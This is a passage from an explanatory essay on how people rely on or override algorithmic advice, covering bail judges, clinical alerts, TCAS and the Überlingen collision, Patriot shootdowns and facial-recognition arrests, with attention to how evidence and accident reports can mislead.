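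To compare the judges with the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how many detained people would have offended or missed court if released. They could because the court's rota assigned defendants to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several judges see similar groups of defendants with low risk scores. Among the people released, 10% offend when a judge releases 70% of the group, 12% when a judge releases 80%, and 14% when a judge releases 90%. Extending the line to 100% gives 16%, the estimated share who would offend if an algorithm released everyone with those scores.

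The researchers then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that no judge looked worse merely for being lenient. Without the rota, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

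The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. That meets one of the two conditions for complementarity, but the study did not test the other, which is whether these judges decided better with the algorithm than without it. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, so a court could not have identified them by either measure. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

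The more skilled judges seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

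The conditions may have favoured the algorithm. Judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report that contained everything the algorithm used and only a few other facts. The hearing usually took less than five minutes. A judge with more time to question the defendant might have found better reasons to disagree with it.

### When the displayed score is wrong

Workers on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information of their own. They decide which calls about abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that scored each case from 1 to 20. If it scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

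The county later discovered a fault that had fed the program wrong data, often zeros in place of real records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores to see how workers had responded to the wrong ones. Workers ordered an investigation in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but in 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions seem to have been sound, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

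The study shows that people can catch a machine's errors in real work, but these errors were unusually easy to catch because the program had misread information that workers could look up correctly in the county's records. Workers would have no such discrepancy to notice if a model misjudged a family from accurate records. The workers had also learned the job before the program was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether newer staff would do as well.

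After the program arrived, workers investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% of similar cases before. Following the score cannot explain the whole rise, because workers investigated these cases about equally often whether the displayed score was high or far too low. Perhaps having the program led them to search the records more carefully. The researchers had no comparison group without the program during the same months, so they could not test this.

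### Alerts that staff ignore

A hotline worker sees one score per case, but hospital software can interrupt a doctor many times a day. Solan reports on a study of 157,483 medication-order alerts. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and about half of these overrides were appropriate, so roughly a quarter of all the alerts ended in an inappropriate override.

The override rate varied with the type of alert. Clinicians overrode 85% of suggestions to switch to a drug on the hospital's preferred list and 78% of recommendations about patients' kidneys. Ignoring a preferred-list suggestion may not harm the patient, while ignoring a kidney recommendation could lead to a dangerous dose. An average override rate hides this difference in risk. The evidence review *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found that prescribing software reduces medication errors overall, even though clinicians often override it.

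Each alert still takes time, and some achieve almost nothing. Hospital software can block a prescription (the mandatory level), warn about it or only display a reminder. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's software stopped 97% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54% at the warning level and only 1% at the reminder level (517 of 52,146). The levels covered different problems, so the wording of the alerts does not explain the whole gap.

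Sepsis alerts have a similar problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested an alert from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, in two county emergency departments. Only 7.6% of the alerts were correct, or about one in 13. By the threshold rule, responding to every alert still makes sense if missing a case of sepsis is more than 12 times as bad as responding needlessly. Missing a case is probably that much worse if the response is a quick look at the patient.

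More seriously, half of the alerts for patients who had sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. An alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating gives them little reason to do anything new. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* gave this as one reason for dismissing alerts. They also dismissed alerts that interrupted urgent work or conflicted with their own assessment.

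Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, suggests why the Epic model gave doctors so little information. Its performance score was 87% on the full data, but 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect the doctors' suspicion. Mirugwe also cites a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023. Many of the ignored alerts were wrong or came too late to help, although a log would make the low rate look like extreme under-reliance.

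Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this with a newer version of Epic's model. With muting, the model was hardly better than chance at predicting which patients would develop sepsis. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early on, and the muting that follows can block a later, well-timed alert.

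Staff do not inevitably ignore sepsis alerts. Mirugwe contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. A study at several hospitals linked TREWS to fewer deaths from sepsis and more timely antibiotics. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the staff's involvement alone.

### Losing the skill to work alone

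Long use could also weaken the person's own judgement, the deskilling that Emanuel and colleagues expect. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting growths during colonoscopy. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues measured how often doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies performed without the AI.

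| Period | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without the AI fell by 6 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. But nobody had randomised which patients were examined without the AI, and critics pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may therefore have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or hurried. Three months is a short time for experienced endoscopists to lose a skill, although they may have watched the screen less closely once they got used to the AI's help.

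The last row gives another reason for doubt, because even with the AI, doctors found fewer adenomas than they had before it was introduced. Lost skill could explain this if the AI made up for only part of the loss, but so could a change in the patients or the workload.

If doctors do lose skill, a hospital can badly misjudge the benefit of advice. Someone who compared the two later groups would credit the AI with a gain of 2.9 percentage points, even though the doctors did 3.1 points worse with the AI than they had originally. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then measure how well all of them do without it.

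### Umpires who can be corrected

From 2006, players in professional tennis matches could challenge a line call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then displayed where the ball had landed. If the call was wrong, Hawk-Eye's verdict replaced it. Officials stayed in practice because they had to make every call before they saw the verdict, as in an answer-first protocol. However, they could not reject the verdict.

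*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterwards. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in both periods, so the researchers could identify wrong calls even when no player objected.

The study found no sign that officials took less care because a machine would catch their mistakes. For balls landing within 10 centimetres of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. But the officials made different mistakes after review was introduced. The rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls landing up to 2 centimetres out, while the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls landing up to 2 centimetres in.

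The two mistakes have different consequences for an official. If Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the point is over and the winner is clear. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls because they are more awkward to correct. Within a match, they also shifted their close calls away from whichever mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, especially after a wrong "out" call.

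Tournaments did not adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments with matches from both periods, the change was somewhat smaller and could have been due to chance. Evidence from within matches makes their explanation more believable, though players also choose which calls to challenge.

The table shows the raw number of mistakes per 100 balls that landed within 10 centimetres of the line.

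| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Wrongly called out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Corrected after a challenge | – | 3.5 |
| Still wrong at the end | 13.9 | 9.0 |

If the officials had kept making the same mistakes as before, review would have left 10.2 wrong calls per 100 instead of 9.0. Their response therefore made review more valuable if both kinds of mistake matter equally, but less valuable if wrongly calling a ball in is more than about four times as bad as wrongly calling one out. Similarly, if a hospital checked its doctors with AI, a stable error rate might hide a rise in the more harmful kind of mistake.

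### Cover for the decision-maker

Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. This is partly because the public can see when a released person reoffends, but nobody can prove that a particular detained person would not have.

A recommendation can change this by letting the judge share the blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied Kentucky, where judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change, but in borderline cases the recommendation raised the number of decisions without money bail by 30% to 40%.

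That estimate accounts for judges who had ignored the predictions until the new policy required judges to consider them. Albright suggests that a judge suffers less for a mistake if the judge was following a recommendation. The data fit this explanation, but judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted, or found it easier to go along with it. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright also found that the recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

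Elections put the same kind of pressure on judges, but towards following the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so public scrutiny did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better.

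### What mock jurors punish

Doctors face the threat of a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on mock-jury research by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The research used two cases, one in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, and one in which a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

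When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Both shares were lower when the AI had also found nothing. Bernstein says missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

These verdicts give a doctor two reasons to agree with the AI. She risks more blame for missing a bleed that the AI flagged, and she has some protection if the AI missed it too. Both reasons could lead to over-reliance, though a false alarm and a false all-clear harm patients in different ways.

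Under the threshold rule, a strong enough fear of blame could change a doctor's decision. In the invented example, the emergency doctor sends a patient home if his second scan is clear, because his chance of a bleed is then only about 2%. If she so feared explaining a flagged bleed to a jury that a miss felt more than 52 times as bad as a needless transfer, she would transfer him despite the clear scan. Bernstein calls such caution "defensive medicine" and worries that it will lead to needless scans, higher costs and more anxious patients.

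An earlier experiment on chemotherapy doses also found that agreeing with AI can protect a doctor from liability. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that when the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting its advice did not make a doctor any safer from liability. Ross quotes the researchers' conclusion that following standard care and following the AI each reduced how liable people thought the doctor was. A doctor whose AI recommends nonstandard care can do only one of these, so she may have little legal reason to prefer standard care even if the AI is wrong.

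In a later experiment, mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist found no brain bleed on a scan but the AI flagged one. Penn State reports that nearly 75% of them thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once. That fell to 53% if the radiologist read it again after the AI's warning and still found nothing.

The second reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. Jurors still gave the radiologist credit for doing it. That is reasonable if second readings usually catch errors, but it also rewards doctors for recording a check that may be too quick to find anything. A thorough check takes time, and jurors considering one injured patient do not see the other patients who had to wait.

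Bettelheim reports that fewer participants ruled against the doctor when they learned how often the AI was wrong. This is sensible because frequent false alarms give a doctor good reason to reject some of the AI's warnings. In a real trial, though, both sides would call experts, and there are few legal precedents. Lawsuits are also a biased sample of a doctor's decisions, because a patient whose doctor rightly ignored a false alarm has no reason to sue. A jury therefore never hears about the harm that the doctor's overrides prevented.

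The AMA has called for laws that protect clinicians when AI products harm patients, and it wants developers to carry liability insurance and publish performance data. Legal protection would reduce the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI but, as in Huang and colleagues' model, it would also give them less reason to check the advice. Protecting only doctors who had made a reasonable check would avoid some of this loss of incentive, provided that courts could tell a useful check from a token one.

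### The duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, and disregard, override or reverse its output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

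These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as some that assist courts. The second applies to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

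Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. In Qazi and colleagues' second trial, errors in the advice lowered doctors' scores despite their training. The article also covers only over-reliance, but people can misuse advice by rejecting it when it is correct. When the knee MRI readers were wrong, they rejected most of the AI's correct advice, and a reminder not to trust it too much could have made them less accurate.

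Mirugwe notes that the Act does not yet specify trials that measure patients' outcomes. A hospital could therefore meet the oversight requirement by appointing a trained doctor with the power to override the AI, without finding out whether her overrides prevent more errors than they cause.

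## Warnings, automatic action and accident reports

Being able to override a machine is of little use to someone who has no time to do it. When the car in front stops suddenly, a driver may have only a second or two to react. Engineers can design the car to warn the driver in that time or to brake by itself.

A warning has to come earlier than automatic action because the driver needs time to react. Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can slow by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers another 30 metres before braking, so the warning must sound at least 55 metres away. In those 30 metres the other car may move off, or the driver may brake unprompted. An automatic system can hold off braking until 25 metres, so it should raise fewer false alarms than a warning early enough to be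 useful.

### Cars that warn and cars that brake

IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers, published an early estimate in *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016). Its updated figures show that automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by 50% and warnings alone by 27%. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared cars of the same model with and without these systems, which were optional extras at the time. People who pay extra for a safety feature may also drive more carefully, which would make the feature look more effective than it is.

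The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, pool their data, has published much larger studies. *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) estimated the effect of warnings with and without automatic braking. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used records of 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, and also covered systems that keep a car in its lane. The table shows the estimated reduction in crashes. The injury column includes injuries of any severity for the 2022 study, but only moderate or worse injuries for the 2025 study.

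| Equipment | Kind of crash | All crashes | Crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning only (2022) | Hitting the vehicle in front | 16% | 19% |
| Collision warning and automatic braking (2022) | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49% | 53% |
| Collision warning and automatic braking (2025) | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49% | 55% |
| Lane warning only (2025) | Leaving the road | 2% (could be chance) | 5% (could be chance) |
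| Lane warning and brief steering correction (2025) | Leaving the road | 5% | 9% |
| Lane warning, steering correction and lane centring (2025) | Leaving the road | 4% | 11% |

On the 2022 figures, of every 100 rear-end crashes that would happen with neither system, 84 would still happen with a warning alone and 51 with a warning and automatic braking. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the braking, but cars with only a warning may also have had older and poorer sensors, and nobody measured braking without a warning. The comparison is hard to update because PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) no longer analysed warning-only cars separately, as so few newer models have just the warning. It found that automatic braking is improving, from a 46% reduction in crashes for the 2015–2017 models to 52% for the 2021–2023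 models.

The lane figures probably reflect how drivers use the systems as well as how good the systems are. The PARTS data showed which systems the factory had fitted to each car but not whether they were switched on, and earlier research found that drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the other features. A lane warning might work well for drivers who leave it on and still have no detectable effect across all the cars that have it.

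### Why the crash records are not an experiment

Nobody assigned these cars to drivers at random, and the crash records do not show how far each car travelled. The researchers therefore compare how often a car hits the one in front with how often it is hit from behind. Being hit from behind should depend on time in traffic and not on the car's own brakes. In an invented example, cars without automatic braking hit the car in front 1,000 times and cars with it do so 500 times, while each group is hit from behind 1,000 times. The ratio of front hits to rear hits falls from 1 to 0.5, which counts as a 50% reduction.

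This method fails if automatic braking changes how often other cars hit the car from behind. Hard, unexpected braking might cause more of these crashes. If it caused 10% more, a true reduction of 45% would look like one of 50%. NHTSA's *PARTS* provides some reassurance, reporting that a study based on each vehicle's mileage estimated a 50% reduction, close to the 48% from the usual method. But mileage doesn't measure how carefully someone drives, so careful owners could still account for part of the benefit.

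Results also differ from the average in some conditions. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 495,253 crashes in which a vehicle hit the one in front. Vehicles with automatic braking made up an unusually large share of the crashes that involved older drivers, curved roads or wintry surfaces. Automatic braking may prevent fewer of these crashes, since brakes of any kind work badly on ice. Differences in who buys the newest cars could also contribute to the larger share, which does not mean that automatic braking caused the crashes.

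### Seconds to avoid a collision in the air

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which gives instructions but traditionally leaves the pilot to carry them out. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to work out how high each one is and how fast it is approaching. From this it estimates the time until that aircraft is closest.

According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, TCAS warns pilots in two stages. Between 20 and 48 seconds before the closest point, it issues a traffic advisory. The pilots look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet. If the danger remains, TCAS issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, with an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. The pilot should start to respond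 within five seconds. TCAS can then strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction until the aircraft are clear of each other.

The wording of a warning matters when the pilot has so little time to act. An older version used the phrase "adjust vertical speed", so the pilot had to work out which way. According to an FAA booklet, the current version uses "level off" instead to make it clearer that the pilot should climb or descend less steeply.

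Pilots rarely get these instructions. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) counted one for every 6,567 flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. Aircraft transmit each advisory to the ground automatically, so the researchers could check the response on radar even when nobody had reported an incident. The full study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

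By the industry's standard method, pilots were following only 38% of the instructions after eight seconds, and in 34% of cases the aircraft was moving the opposite way. But this method can count a correct response as a failure. An aircraft in level flight needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent at the expected acceleration, so a pilot who takes the full five seconds allowed for reacting would reach that rate after about 8.1 seconds.

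A second method allowed for this. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, reports that by this method 55% of responses followed the instruction and only 1% went the opposite way. After 12 seconds the two methods nearly agreed, at 55% and 54%. Many of the remaining responses were in the right direction but too weak, while others overshot. For instructions to climb or descend, compliance never exceeded 33% by either method.

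Some pilots may have had an understandable reason to hesitate. Two thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, and these often arise when controllers have already separated the aircraft correctly. If one aircraft is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another, TCAS can predict a collision even though the pilot intends to stop in time. But levelling off early does little harm, so by the threshold rule the pilot should do it even if a collision is very unlikely. Michalski and Drozdowski also found that aircraft passed further apart vertically when pilots complied.

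### When the aircraft flies the manoeuvre

Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow TCAS instructions, including by letting the autopilot fly them. This should remove the delay while a pilot reacts, and the weak or excessive control movements that follow. The crew can still disconnect the autopilot, so they now decide whether to intervene instead of whether to act.

In simulated flights, Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots followed an instruction for an average of 96.6% of its duration, but followed it throughout in only 68% of runs. Training helped, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Having the autopilot respond automatically raised the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced compliance when the instruction was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may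 have been unwilling to let the autopilot take them towards the aircraft they were trying to avoid. Comparing the same airlines before and after they installed the automatic response would show whether these results hold in service.

Fighter jets have taken automation further. Pilots who fly low or turn hard can fly a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. DefenceTalk counts 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

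The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, it takes over at the last instant to fly the aircraft away from the ground. This delay gives a conscious pilot every chance to recover first, and it means the system seldom interferes with deliberate low flying. The system also works when the pilot can't respond to a warning. Air Force Reserve Command describes how it saved a trainee who had lost consciousness in a hard turn during air combat practice in Arizona.

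Air Combat Command reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical, the true failure rate is probably below about one in 550. An Air Force spokesman quoted by Asia Times credited the system with saving 10 lives and nine aircraft, a count that is now several years old. The Air Force investigates each case before counting it as a save, and the system is still in use (Air Education and Training Command, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

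This is strong evidence that the system has prevented deaths, because some of those pilots could not have saved themselves. The number of saves does not measure the whole effect, because it leaves out recoveries the pilot did not need and crashes that happened despite the system. A better measure would be the rate of ground crashes per flying hour before and after the system was introduced.

Automatic action is unusually well suited to preventing aircraft from flying into the ground, because the ground doesn't move, an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm, and the pilot gets control back within seconds. None of these three conditions holds for firing a missile automatically.

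### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Within seconds, the automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Germany's air accident investigators published their report in 2004.

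The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first resolution advisories, and all 71 people aboard died.

The Tupolev crew under-relied on TCAS, but their mistake was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Their human adviser, the controller, had a radar screen, had spoken first and sounded sure. He did not know what TCAS had instructed, and he told them the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. The investigators found that the rules on what to do when the controller and TCAS disagreed were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS.

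The Boeing's crew correctly followed their TCAS instruction but still died. TCAS had chosen their manoeuvre on the assumption that the other aircraft would climb, so the benefit of following it depended on the other crew. A later instruction could have corrected for this, but EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) explains that the older version would not reverse an instruction while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. It lists this flaw as a contributory factor both at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu in Japan. The newer version can reverse the instruction in that situation.

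### Friendly aircraft and false missiles

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew trusted that classification and fired, believing they were the target.

The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had little training in recognising false alarms. The system's criteria for such missiles were also too broad for the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The board thought that if the crew had held fire for longer, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

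Waiting would therefore have given the crew better evidence, but they did not know that. If the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. They were in a worse position than the volunteers in the simulated drone strikes, who had no time limit on their final choice and were in no danger.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board reasoned that with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very rare error was likely to cause some shootdowns. Operators had much less reason to trust the system when it classified an object as a missile while almost everything in the air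 was friendly than they would have had during a heavy missile attack. The board wanted operators to have more control over the largely automatic system.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is the best-known case of someone correctly rejecting a machine's warning. On 26 September, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

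Petrov later said that he had not been sure, but that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and had little confidence in the new system. He had better reasons to wait than the Patriot crew did, because ground radar would detect real missiles within minutes and confirming a false attack could have contributed to a nuclear war. But if the missiles had been real, people would now cite the same reasoning as a standard example of algorithm aversion.

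The evidence is also weaker than for the other cases. The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, and most of what is known comes from accounts that Petrov and a former commander gave years later. There is no public official investigation to check those accounts against. Petrov did not have the authority to launch anything, and nobody can say how close the false alarm came to causing a war.

### Matches with time to check

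Police who receive a match from facial-recognition software usually have days or months to check it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop more than a year earlier. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving-licence photograph. A security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, then picked him out of a set of photographs. Williams had nothing to do with the theft but spent about 30 hours in custody.

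The contractor's choice added little to the evidence from the software's match. The software searches for the faces most similar to the one in the video, so an innocent person it finds is likely to resemble the thief, and a witness may choose that person for the same reason. Counting the match and the choice as separate evidence is the same mistake the emergency doctor makes when she counts one faint patch twice. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer hold a photo line-up on the basis of a match alone.

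Such checks matter more when the database is large. Suppose the software wrongly matches one innocent face in a million. A search of 10 million photographs would then produce about ten false matches, even if the culprit was not in the database. So even with a tiny error rate per comparison, a match can be very weak evidence against any one person.

Similar mistakes have continued. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, over an indecent exposure. Here too, the victim had picked him from a set of photographs after the software suggested him. That August, *The New York Times* reported that he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and that his phone's location data placed him miles away. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

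In January 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that 15 US police departments had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence against them. It identified eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. The checking rule clearly favored checking in most of these cases, because calling about an alibi or looking at someone's height takes little time and a wrongful arrest does great harm. More time helps only if someone uses it to find evidence that did not come from the match.

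### What accident reports leave out

None of these cases can settle whether people should trust the machine, because the lesson each one suggests depends on whether the system was right. Überlingen, where it was right, seems to support trusting the machine, while the Patriot shootdowns and the wrongful arrests, where it was wrong, seem to support the opposite.

| | People followed the system | People overrode the system |
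|---|---|---|
| The system was right | No accident, and usually no report | Überlingen |
| The system was wrong | Patriot shootdowns, wrongful arrests | The 1983 false alarm |

The first cell may contain far more cases than the other three, but we hear about almost none of them. If a pilot climbs on a TCAS instruction and the other aircraft passes safely below, there is no accident to investigate. Even a rightly ignored false alarm seldom becomes known, and the 1983 one did only because the stakes were so high and someone later talked about it.

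Accident reports leave out the cases that ended safely, so they can make the safer choice look like the more dangerous one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots follow 95,000 instructions and ignore 5,000, and that ten accidents happen after an instruction is followed and five after one is ignored. Two thirds of the accident reports would involve pilots who followed the instruction. Yet the accident rate would be about one per 10,000 instructions followed and ten per 10,000 ignored.

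Reports of wrongful arrests have the same gap. They omit guilty people whom a match helped find, and false matches that a detective checked and rejected. They also omit innocent people who never learned that software had picked them out, or who pleaded guilty to avoid a trial. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many searches the police made.

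Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators and readers judge the people involved. The crew at Überlingen had only seconds to choose between the instruction to climb and a controller's order. Knowing about the collision makes the instruction to climb look like the obvious one to follow. It is fairer to judge people by what someone with the same information would have done, and by how often that choice would have turned out well across similar cases.

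Investigations are still the best source on how a failure happened. A cockpit recording can show that a co-pilot noticed the contradiction, and an inquiry can trace a crew's trust in a machine to their training. Averages from crash data lack this detail. The Überlingen investigation identified both the conflicting rules and the missing reversal, which rule-makers and engineers could then fix without knowing how common the problem was.

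Researchers need routine records of every warning, whether or not anything went wrong, to calculate rates. Airlines check how their own crews respond to TCAS, but Drozdowski and Michalski say the airlines typically do not share the results. The European radar study instead used signals that aircraft transmit anyway, so it could count both the pilots who complied and those who did not. It could not establish why so many responded too weakly or too late.
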